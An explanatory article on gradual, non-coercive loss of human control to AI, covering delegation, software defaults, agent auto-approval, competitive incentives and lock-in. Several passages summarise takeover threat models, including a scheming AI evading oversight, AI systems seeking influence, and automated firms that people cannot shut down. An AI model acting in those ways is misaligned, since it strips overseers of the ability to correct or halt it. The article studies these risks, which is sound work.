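# How People Can Lose Control to AI Gradually and Without Coercion: Defaults, Incentives and Infrastructure Lock-in

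## What it means to lose control without being forced

Gradual loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) happens when people keep the right to decide but have less and less power to change what happens. It requires neither a hostile machine nor a conspiracy. People hand tasks to AI systems because the systems are quick, cheap or already switched on, and each handover makes sense to the person who makes it. After enough handovers, they may no longer be able to judge the results or afford to take the work back. Researchers study this under several names, including "passive loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment", and disagree about how far it could go. A mild case is a firm that can't leave its software supplier. The extreme case, a permanent end to human influence over the economy, culture and the state, is still a hypothesis.

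In a synthesis of AI safety research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% at the end of 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. Over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Those figures are now out of date, and by December 2026 more than a billion people use AI. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending orders, have changed even faster. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour. The strongest now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, the number of people using AI is a poor guide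 to how many decisions they have handed over to it. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has given up very little control, and data on adoption by occupation are scarce, especially outside the US.

### Authority on paper, control in practice

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overturn a decision. Effective control is the ability to change an outcome in practice, without more loss or disruption than one can bear, and with enough understanding to know when to do it. People usually have both or neither, so we rarely need to distinguish them. An invented but ordinary case shows how someone can have one without the other.

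A self-employed electrician subscribes to an AI agent that prices jobs. In the first month, she reads every quote before it goes out. She knows what cable costs and how long it takes to rewire an old house, and she corrects the agent twice. By the third year, the agent writes the quotes, orders the parts, chases unpaid invoices and prepares her tax return. Her customers now expect a price within minutes. She hasn't looked up a wholesale price in eighteen months, and her job records are in a format that only the agent's software can read.

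Her formal authority has not changed. She owns the business, can overrule any quote, and can cancel the subscription at a month's notice. If the agent starts to underprice her work by 8%, on jobs that should bring in £120,000 a year, she loses £9,600 a year. In the first month she would have caught the error on the first quote, but now she sees a full diary and a low bank balance, which could have many innocent explanations.

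### When delegation becomes a loss of control

Delegation means letting an AI system make or prepare a decision that a person could make. Whether it amounts to a loss of control depends on three questions:

1. Can the person notice that the delegation has gone wrong?
2. Can she withdraw it?
3. Can she bear the cost of withdrawing it?

A "no" to any one of these questions is enough, but they are worth asking separately because the remedies differ. Suppose the electrician would need 60 hours to relearn prices and rebuild her records, in time that would otherwise earn her £45 an hour. Taking the pricing back would cost her £2,700, which she would recover in under four months with £9,600 a year at stake. She can afford to withdraw but doesn't know she should, and a friend in the trade could fix that by pricing one job in twenty as a check. If instead she spotted the error at once, but rebuilding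 meant six weeks without new work and she had savings for only four, she would know she should withdraw but be unable to afford it.

Suppose instead that the error is 1%, or £1,200 a year. Recovering the £2,700 would take 27 months, and she might reasonably carry on as before. She hasn't lost control, since she could act but prefers not to. The line between being unable to act and finding it not worth the effort is blurry in practice, and much of the disagreement over whether people are losing control or choosing convenience depends on where they draw that line.

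In an organisation, the three answers may belong to different people. A clerk notices the error, a director has the power to withdraw the system, and the customers suffer the interruption. The organisation can fail the test even if all of them are competent and well-meaning.

Users of current AI often find it hard to notice when a system is going wrong. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare AI decision aids with older equipment. A radiologist running an MRI scanner can see when a patient stops holding their breath, knows that this will spoil the image, and pauses the scan. Most AI systems come without such warnings. They become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, but users often can't tell which inputs those are, and small changes to an input can produce a badly wrong answer with a high confidence score. Users have only a general accuracy figure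 and no good way to decide when to doubt a particular output, so some trust the system too little and others too much.

The same philosophers give the best objection to treating delegation itself as the problem. A programmer who works with an AI coding assistant for years may lose some ability to write code alone. Buijsman and colleagues think this may be unproblematic if the programmer and the assistant together produce better code than the programmer used to. Relying on a tool for one task often gives people more freedom to pursue larger goals, as it did when they stopped doing long division by hand. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes a stricter view. He holds that handing over decision-making completely is already a loss of control, because the system then pursues goals without following human commands or intentions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from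 Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts his classification.

The objection shows that less unaided skill doesn't always mean less control. But the programmer gains control only if they can still tell good code from bad, and keeps that gain only while the assistant stays available on tolerable terms. Buijsman and colleagues also limit their own example, since they regard losing autonomy over decisions and values as much more serious than losing it over coding or mental arithmetic. A person who can't multiply can still want the right thing and check whether they got it.

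The electrician's business also illustrates other recurring terms. A default is what happens if nobody makes a choice, as when the agent's quote goes out after an hour unless she stops it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when it is wrong. Skill erosion is the decline of a person's or organisation's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it, as has happened to her feel for prices. Her switching cost is everything it takes to leave the system, including money, time, lost data, retraining and interrupted service. She is in lock-in if that cost keeps her with an agent she would not choose today. Hysteresis is a system's dependence on its past, so that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. She took the agent on because it was cheap, but if the subscription triples in price, her old knowledge won't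 come back. A fallback is a maintained way of doing the work without the AI system, such as trained staff, manual procedures or a second supplier. Hers could be an apprentice who still prices some jobs by hand.

### How it differs from a ban, a power grab or a scheming AI

A prohibition takes away formal authority. If a law forbade electricians to set their own prices, every electrician would know about it and know whom to lobby. When people lose control gradually, nobody forbids anything, so there is no single moment when the loss becomes clear and no obvious person or institution to complain to.

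When people seize power, those who gain it planned to, and AI could help them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that the existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group. The paper is also concerned that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems, with humans in general losing it. The two cases can overlap, since a supplier may profit from its customers' dependence, but that dependence can arise without anyone intending it.

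The third neighbouring concept is a takeover by a scheming AI, one that pursues its goals by evading human oversight. Recovery is hard in that case because the system resists correction. The electrician's agent doesn't resist correction. Developers could test it for deception and correctly find none, but she would be no better off.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful oversight. Passive loss can also happen when people stop checking a system because they trust it and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

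That edition also defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. This definition suits active loss of control better than passive, because effective control, as defined above, concerns the outcome as well as the system. The electrician can halt her agent at any time, but she may not still have a business in the spring if she does.

Research has concentrated on active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* described passive scenarios as particularly little studied, and its own chapter discussed them for only a paragraph before setting them aside. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limits of validity.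 They excluded passive and delegated pathways, so their rating shouldn't be taken as evidence for or against the process described here.

The 2026 edition keeps the distinction in a footnote and discusses similar scenarios, in part, under human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It requires values that are truly one's own, the opportunity and freedom to act, and the competence to understand and plan. Legal rights affect the freedom to act but can't supply the competence, so someone can hold every right and still fall short of autonomy. The evidence they collect is mostly about individuals at particular tasks, such as clinicians who detected tumours about 6% less well without AI after some months of working with it, or people who left an AI's mistakes uncorrected when correcting them took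 extra effort. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that such effects could add up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold, and say that methods for measuring this are lacking. They also note that people delegate because it is convenient, so measures that make them work unaided conflict with what they want and give up some of the benefit.

### Where the idea comes from

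The worry is much older than computers. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville tried in 1840 to describe a kind of oppression for which "despotism" and "tyranny" seemed the wrong words. He imagined a mild government that sees to its citizens' security, pleasures and main concerns, and so makes the exercise of their own judgement "less useful and less frequent". It rarely forces anyone to act. He thought it could coexist with the outward forms of freedom, including elections, in which people leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master. People who have given up managing small affairs, he argued, lose the habit of judgement and then choose badly in large ones. Tocqueville's account differs from the AI case in that a sovereign still manages people's affairs.

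In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gave an account that involves no sovereign. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to match the available means. Efficiency and speed make sense as standards for a machine, but people who work among machines begin to apply them to leisure, learning and conversation. One example is the vogue for speed-reading courses, which turned reading into a matter of words per minute. Winner acknowledged that a car still has a driver, but he thought the driver's relation to the car had become problematic. His argument is interpretive, relies more on examples and other theorists than on measurement, and does not claim that the outcome is necessary. It still complicates the first question of the test, because users may never notice that a system has gone wrong if it has changed what they count as going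 well.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its modern form in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure and badly for the rest, and he argues that machine learning widens this gap. It is better at reducing reported crimes than at preventing crime, and better at raising someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Companies, police forces and legislatures come to pursue the measurable proxies. People do get richer for a while, and they may never agree on when things went wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The post also describes leaders who keep their "nominal authority" but find that they no longer control what their institutions do. That description fits this subject closely, but it comes from the post's second half, which concerns active loss of control to AI systems that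 seek influence for themselves. Only the first half describes passive loss of control.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in the comments under Christiano's post that the halfway state is unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the earlier damage, unless they have lost the power to do so, in which case they will go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano had granted earlier in the exchange that the period in which people could still have acted might look quite brief to an onlooker. "Gradual" in this literature therefore means that the process has many steps, which need not take decades.

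Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which extremely powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken social and political systems until a triggering event causes a collapse beyond recovery. The early part of the accumulative path resembles the gradual loss of control described here. But the disruptions Kasirzadeh lists include cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation, which involve people with bad intentions, and the path ends in a visible breakdown, which a quiet loss of control might never produce.

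Kulveit and colleagues combined these ideas in a paper released in January 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that replacing people with AI step by step could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if AI systems never make a coordinated bid for power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. The most contested part of the hypothesis is that the loss would be permanent. Tocqueville expected the elective despotism he described to be "a short-lived monster" because its own failings would ruin it, and the nation would then either build freer institutions or fall back under a single master. Kulveit and colleagues accept that bad systems used to fall in roughly this way, because they depended on human beings and eventually collapsed if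 they failed to meet basic human needs. They fear that AI could remove this dependence, so that such systems might survive without meeting those needs.

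## Defaults: what happens when nobody chooses

Somebody has to choose what each piece of software does when its user decides nothing. The electrician's agent sends each quote after an hour unless she stops it. Its maker could have had it wait for her approval instead, and her formal authority would be the same. But on a day when she is up a ladder until six, the agent sends every quote without her review, whereas the other default would have held them all until she approved them.

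Defaults are unavoidable, so the existence of one is not evidence of manipulation. To assess effective control, we need to know how many people keep a default they would reject if they thought about it, and why.

### Why people keep the preset option

Psychologists give three reasons why people keep defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls them ease, endorsement and endowment. Changing a setting takes effort, if only to find the right menu. People also read a preset option as a recommendation, because they assume that whoever chose it had a good reason. Finally, people measure gains and losses from the default. If the electrician turns off automatic sending, she gains a check on her prices but loses fast replies, and people tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size.

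According to the effort explanation, a person switches only if the gain outweighs the effort. Suppose everyone would do better with a different option, and their gains from switching are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the effort of switching is 6 on the same scale, the 60% of people who would gain less than that keep an option that is worse for them. If the effort falls to 3, only 30% do.

Each of these people is right not to switch, because switching would cost them more than they would gain. But the waste is still large. If switching were free, the average gain would be 5 per person. At a cost of 6, only 40% switch, and they gain 8 on average, or 2 after the cost. That averages 0.8 per person across the whole population.

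Endorsement and endowment change how much people think they would gain by switching. Suppose switching would give someone 8 units of benefit, lose them 3 and take effort equivalent to 4. The net gain is 5, so switching is worth the effort. But if endowment makes the loss feel twice as large, the gain seems to be only 2, and they keep the default. Endorsement has a similar effect, because a default that looks like expert advice makes the alternative seem worse than it is.

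The rule also assumes that everyone considers whether to switch. If a share *a* of people never do, and switching has a cost *c* on the same scale of 0 to 10, the share who stay is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*/10. With a third of people inattentive and a cost of 6, about 73% stay. Even if switching were free, a third would still stay because they never think about leaving.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people to compare opt-out versions of a choice, in which people get something unless they refuse it, with opt-in versions, in which they get it only if they ask. The opt-out versions raised take-up by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where the choice was a plain yes or no, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

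That figure is the difference between results under two opposite defaults, so it can exaggerate how far either default moves people from what they would choose without one. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) describes an organ-donor experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default and 42% when not donating was. With no default, 79% agreed, so the first default raised agreement by three points and the second lowered it by 37. White also cites a study of retirement saving in which 86% of new employees joined a plan when enrolled automatically and 50% when they had to sign up.

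Results vary widely between studies. Of the 58 that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices, possibly because people hold firmer views about the environment. Two raters also scored each study for the three explanations. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, but no larger where leaving it took more effort.

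This does not fit well with the simple rule, which considers only effort. But Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution because the raters' scores were rough and few of the studies deliberately varied how much effort it took to opt out. Governments and companies vary this a great deal. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

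Publication bias is also a problem, because researchers and journals tend to drop experiments that find no effect, which inflates the average of the rest. When Jachimowicz and colleagues corrected for missing studies, their estimate rose to 0.80 instead of falling, but they advise caution here too, since such checks are less reliable when results vary this widely.

A tougher correction for publication bias exists for nudges, the wider family of design changes that steer people without forbidding anything or changing the price much. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects put the average nudge effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method, which combines several models of publication bias, reduced the estimate to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults,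 the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, which is compatible with no average effect or a fairly large one. They gave no separate estimate for defaults.

Some nudges can still work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that true effects vary widely in the corrected models, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 under the method that Maier and colleagues used. On those numbers, roughly three nudges in ten would have a true effect above 0.2. The same analysis argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Few published results are negative, so under that assumption a great many negative ones must have gone unpublished. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to both the corrected and uncorrected averages because they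 pool studies that have little in common.

We can learn almost nothing about defaults from the finding that nudges have smaller effects in government trials than in academic ones, though people sometimes cite it against defaults. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, gathered 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", covering more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 in academic journals. In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which is a good reason to distrust averages taken from journals. But they left out default changes, which appeared in only one of the units' trials, and they note that defaults tend to have larger effects than other nudges.

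For these reasons, 27 points is a risky forecast for any particular default, and probably too high for many. The claim that defaults have no effect fits the evidence worse, because it is inconsistent with the results from retirement plans.

### Why organ registers mislead

Organ donation is the favourite textbook example of a powerful default. In a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries, about 98% of people counted as donors where the law presumed consent, and about 15% where they had to sign up. In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) tracked how many people actually became donors after death in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, before and after each switched to presumed consent. Donations were already rising by nearly 3% a year, and the switch did not raise them further.

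*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that didn't, using data from 2000 to 2023. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Follow-up surveys and experiments suggested that living donations fell because people believed the new rule had dealt with the organ shortage, so they felt less need to offer a kidney themselves.

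By contrast, an earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020), concluded that consent, donation and transplant rates are all higher under presumed consent, although it treats presumed consent as one factor among many. The newer studies are more convincing on this point because they compare each country with its own earlier trend or with countries that kept the old rule.

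Either way, registering someone as an organ donor doesn't guarantee a transplant. Doctors still have to approach the family, relatives can often refuse, and the hospital needs trained staff. A default that changes only the register leaves these people free to decide otherwise. Software defaults often take effect without anyone else having to act, as when the preset search engine answers a query or the electrician's agent sends a quote.

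### Search engines

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements that locked in its default position (Simpson Thacher, 2024, *D.C. District Court Rules Against Google in Search Antitrust Case*). The court also found that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

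The antitrust scholar Geoffrey Manne objected to the ruling, pointing out in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* that Google has 80% of searches even on Windows devices, where the default browser is Edge and the default search engine is Microsoft's Bing. People evidently leave a default they dislike enough. However, one common way to leave is to install Google's browser, Chrome, which also uses Google search by default, so the 80% doesn't show how many people ever changed a search setting.

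*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate preference from inertia. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom searched mainly with Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. Almost 99% of the Chrome users searched mainly with Google, while nearly three-quarters of the few Edge users searched with Bing. The researchers intervened because that pattern alone can't show whether the default kept users on a search engine or they had picked the browser that suited them.

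The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted and helped them set it up, much as the choice screens required in Europe do. Only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing, even though effort and inattention were no longer obstacles. This seems to support Manne's side of the argument.

Allcott and colleagues offered a second group money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again. For $10, 58% of Google users switched, and a third of those kept Bing after the payments stopped. Most of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. They had been choosing Google based on a guess about Bing, and with Google as the default, they had had no reason to test that guess.

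A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody prompted them to choose again afterward. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches fell slowly, to 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of the people still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and found that switching costs were negligible but 34% of users were persistently inattentive. In the formula above, *c* is close to zero and *a* is about a third, so making it easier to switch would achieve little. The other barrier is lack of experience with the alternative, because even attentive people who can switch easily will stay if they underrate it. They fail the first question in the test for loss of control, which is whether a person can notice that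 something has gone wrong. The stakes in search are small, though, since the model implies that the median Chrome user would accept $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks.

The same experiment shows that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences. A payment of $1 brought Bing's share to 31% and $10 brought it to 64%, but $25 raised it only to 74%. Some people would not give up Google for any sum on offer. If their browser came with a default they disliked, they would have the nuisance of changing it or, if they weren't paying attention, would keep using it. The model predicts that making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 percentage points to its share and cost consumers $73 each a year, because many would go on using a search engine they liked less. The participants were better educated and better paid than most American adults, and the experiment did not cover phones,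 where changing a default may take more effort.

### AI assistants that arrive switched on

Microsoft has changed the default for its AI assistant, Copilot, more than once. In mid-March 2026, Windows 11 stopped installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically. By late June the automatic installations had resumed, according to PCWPlus's Hungarian report *Mégis ránkerőlteti a Microsoft a Copilotot* and Marks's (2026) *Microsoft is quietly reinstalling Copilot on Windows 11*. In August, Microsoft announced that it would merge its work and consumer Copilot apps. Barr (2026), in *Microsoft Is Combining Its Copilot AI Into One App*, thought that a single app might be easier for uninterested people to ignore.

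An installed assistant that nobody opens, like an entry in a donor register, adds to a count. Its maker can report how many machines it is on, but no decision has passed to an AI system. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite evidence that defaults have less influence on people who are suspicious of whoever set them.

Other defaults take effect without any action by the user. Google puts AI-written summaries above the links on many searches, so people see them whether or not they wanted an AI answer. Meta had added an AI assistant to WhatsApp in the US and some other countries by April 2024. It began adding the assistant in Europe in March 2025, with a button that users could ignore but not remove. In late 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer office subscriptions and raised the price. Existing subscribers could avoid the increase by switching to a "Classic" plan without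 Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden this option from customers until they began to cancel.

The product's maker sets most of these defaults, although a workplace administrator can often change them for everyone. The maker gains users, and sometimes revenue and data, without persuading people one at a time. An administrator has one configuration to support instead of several hundred. Users get a tool that works without setup, and some will like something they would never have looked for, as the people paid to try Bing did. But if a default suits a user badly, most of the loss falls on that user rather than on whoever chose it.

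If the findings on search engine defaults carry over to AI, preset assistants will also affect what people can compare. Someone whose word processor offers a draft of every letter soon learns what AI drafts are like, but learns much less about whether their own draft or a rival assistant's would have been better. Over time, they may come to prefer the preset assistant because they have nothing to compare it with.

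### Agents that act unless someone stops them

An AI agent's most important default is what it may do without asking. An agent that edits files, runs commands or sends messages can pause for approval before each action, or go ahead with anything its user hasn't ruled out. Many coding agents offer both settings, and often a third in which approving an action once also approves later actions of the same kind. If the user is away, an agent that has to ask will wait, while one with automatic approval will carry on as if the user had consented.

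Automatic approval can be sensible. Suppose the electrician needs three minutes to check a quote and her time is worth £45 an hour, so each check costs her £2.25. If one quote in 50 is wrong, and a wrong one loses her £100, an unchecked quote costs her £2 on average. She is slightly better off approving quotes unchecked, even if she would have caught every error.

A year later she is quoting for whole-house rewires, and a wrong quote loses her £600. An unchecked quote now costs her £12 on average, while the three-minute check still costs £2.25. The agent is still using the setting she chose for small jobs, which was a good choice for them. She ought to change it, but nothing has happened to make her think of it.

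Inattention could do more damage with agents than with search engines. The people who forgot to switch back from Bing at least saw its results page every day. A user may never see most of what an agent does, and few people have strong preferences about each file it edits. They do care about payments and about messages sent under their own name. A maker could therefore have the agent ask before taking those actions and proceed by default with the rest. But each extra question takes up some of the time the agent is meant to save, and an agent that asks often will look slow beside one that doesn't.

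## Incentives: why each adopter gains by handing over decisions

Checking an AI agent's work takes time, and a competitor who skips the checks can use that time to win customers. Suppose the electrician and a rival in the same town both use agents to draft quotes, read every quote before it goes out, and reply to customers the next morning. Then the rival lets his agent send quotes under £500 without his review. Those customers hear back within minutes, and he wins most of the small jobs. A month later, she does the same to win them back. He then raises his limit to £2,000, and she raises hers to match.

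By the end of the year, most quotes in the town go out without anyone reading them first. The two electricians made a few decisions about where to set a limit, each a sensible response to what the other had just done, and neither intended to end the checks.

### A game between two firms

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by making a particular choice whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. In the version below, two firms each decide whether to keep or drop human checks, and the numbers are points of annual profit.

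| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps checks** | Firm 3, rival 3 | Firm 1, rival 4 |
| **Firm drops checks** | Firm 4, rival 1 | Firm 2, rival 2 |

If the rival keeps its checks, the firm earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If the rival drops its checks, the firm earns 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. The firm earns 1 more by dropping its checks either way, so it doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their checks and earn 2, when they could have earned 3 by keeping them.

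The result assumes that checks save the firms more than they cost. A fast quote wins customers only while the other firm is slow. Once both are fast, they share the same customers as before but have more wrong quotes to correct. If the agents were so accurate that the checks caught nothing, both firms would earn more without the checks and there would be no dilemma. Some disagreements about automation are about which of these situations applies to a particular trade.

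Liability can reverse the result. Suppose a firm that drops its checks expects to pay *L* points a year in claims. It then earns 4 − *L* against a rival with checks and 2 − *L* against a rival without them. If it keeps its checks, it earns 3 and 1 respectively, so both firms keep their checks if *L* is more than 1.

Expected liability is the cost of a claim multiplied by the chance that someone brings it and wins. Suppose a firm gains £100,000 a year by dropping checks, but this causes two extra errors a year, each of which costs a customer £400,000. If customers recover their losses in one case in ten, the firm expects to pay £80,000 a year and still gains by dropping the checks. At one in five, it expects to pay £160,000 and does better to keep them.

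Firms that compete for years can sometimes keep their checks in place without a court. Suppose each firm keeps its checks as long as the other does, but drops them for good after the other's first lapse. A firm that lapses gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year. It does better to keep its checks if it values each year's profit more than half as much as the previous year's, as most firms presumably do. However, this works only if each firm can tell whether the other is still checking, and a quote looks the same whether or not anyone has read it.

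### How single users stop checking, and what follows for everyone

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the same ranking of payoffs to AI users in general. Its model starts with one user, with five possible strategies. The most demanding is to argue with the AI's output and accept a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it. The user can also develop the work with the AI over several rounds, audit the output before using it, check it only when the stakes are high ("selective offloading"), or accept it by default unless an error is obvious ("instrumental delegation").

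In Hila's model, a user's next strategy depends on their current one, their history of past use, the type of user they are and three signals: how competent the AI seems, how noticeable its errors are and how much effort checking takes. Someone who wants to understand a subject tends to delegate more as trust grows, then pull back after finding errors. A wary user starts by auditing everything and later audits only important work. A user who mainly wants to produce a lot settles into accepting outputs by default. That habit is hard to break because people find most errors by checking, so a user who has stopped checking sees few errors and may conclude that the AI is reliable.

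To get from one user to many, Hila adapts a formula that the economist Brian Arthur used to explain why inferior technologies can persist:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *U* is what each user gains from delegating when *n* users do so, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort needed to get them, and *r* is the benefit each additional user adds by working the same way. In Arthur's version, a technology keeps getting more attractive as more people adopt it. Hila's version allows quality to fall once delegation is widespread, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

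A hypothetical example shows how delegating decisions can trap people. Suppose each person's benefit is the quality of their work divided by the effort it takes, plus 2 if they work the same way as everyone else. Checked work has a quality of 10 and takes 4 units of effort. Delegated work takes only 2 units, but its quality falls steadily from 10 when almost nobody delegates to 4 when everybody does. If everyone checks, each person gets 10/4 + 2, or 4.5. The first person to delegate gets about 10/2, or 5, and so gains by switching. Once everyone delegates, each person gets 4/2 + 2, or 4, which is less than when everyone checked. But anyone who goes back to checking while the others delegate gets only 10/4, or 2.5.

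Delegating is the better choice for each user however many others delegate. If a share *s* of users delegate, each of them gets 5 − *s*, while those who still check get 4.5 − 2*s*. Nobody makes a mistake, but once everyone delegates, each user gets 4, half a point less than when everyone checked. Hila calls this "delegation lock-in". The paper ranks payoffs without measuring them, so it shows that lock-in could happen but not how often it does.

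Hila argues that the spread of delegation depends on whether people only watch each other or also talk. If colleagues only see others producing more work, they conclude that checking the AI's work puts them at a disadvantage, and delegation spreads. If they discuss what use is acceptable, they make commitments that they feel bound to keep. A small team does best when everyone discloses their AI use and records where their information came from. It does less well when nobody does, but each member is still better off doing what the others do. Both arrangements are therefore stable, and a conversation may be enough to move the team from the worse one to the better one.

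Discussion achieves less among thousands of strangers, because each can benefit from other people's care without being careful. For groups that large, Hila relies on institutions, since audits, disclosure rules and penalties change the payoffs much as liability does in the game between two firms. Hila also thinks a mixed outcome is plausible, in which a lasting minority of careful users keeps default acceptance from becoming universal. The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on discussion, because a team can just as easily talk itself into going faster.

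### Employers that ask for more AI use

Employers can also push people to delegate work to AI. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. A Microsoft executive told managers that year to consider AI use when assessing employees, and Meta announced that it would make "AI-driven impact" part of its reviews from 2026.

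None of these policies requires anyone to stop checking, but an employer can count how often people use a tool much more easily than it can count the errors they catch, and an hour spent finding an AI's mistake may look unproductive. An employee who wants a good review then has a reason to delegate, even if the employer would prefer careful work. These examples come from three technology companies, so they don't show how common such policies are elsewhere.

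In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on its study of more than 20 companies in four industry groups, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). Where those companies had introduced AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent change in the skills the work required. People had therefore kept a role in these companies, although a job title such as "supervisor" doesn't show how much the person holding it can change.

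AI companies have gone further. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

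These figures measure who writes the code, and engineers may still decide what to build and whether to release it. But with 45 times as much code to read, even an engineer who went from one hour of review a day to eight would give each line less than a fifth of the attention it used to get. An engineer who insisted on the old standard would lose most of the extra output, while colleagues who accepted a lower standard would keep it.

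### Chains of automated companies

Trade between firms can also add to the pressure. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical "production web" that begins with an assistant that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff, so they automate most of their own work. Later tools replace engineers and other employees. Companies that insist on keeping people can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.

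Automated companies in the story also prefer to deal with each other because they can agree on terms faster. Eventually they supply one another with everything they need, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. The story ends with people unable to agree on when or how to shut them down.

In this story, a firm that keeps its human checks loses trading partners as well as customers, and it loses more of them as other firms automate. Suppose this lowers the payoff in the two-firm game for keeping checks against an automated rival from 1 to 0, and that the expected liability for dropping them is 1.5. If both firms have checks, neither gains by dropping them, because 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than 3. If both have already dropped them, neither gains by restoring them, because 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is more than 0. The penalty is therefore large enough to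 prevent the change but too small to reverse it, which is a simple case of hysteresis.

In their illustration, Critch and Russell assume that software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people, and that regulators fail. But they acknowledge that governments already regulate some harms too gradual for anyone to notice, such as small amounts of lead in food.

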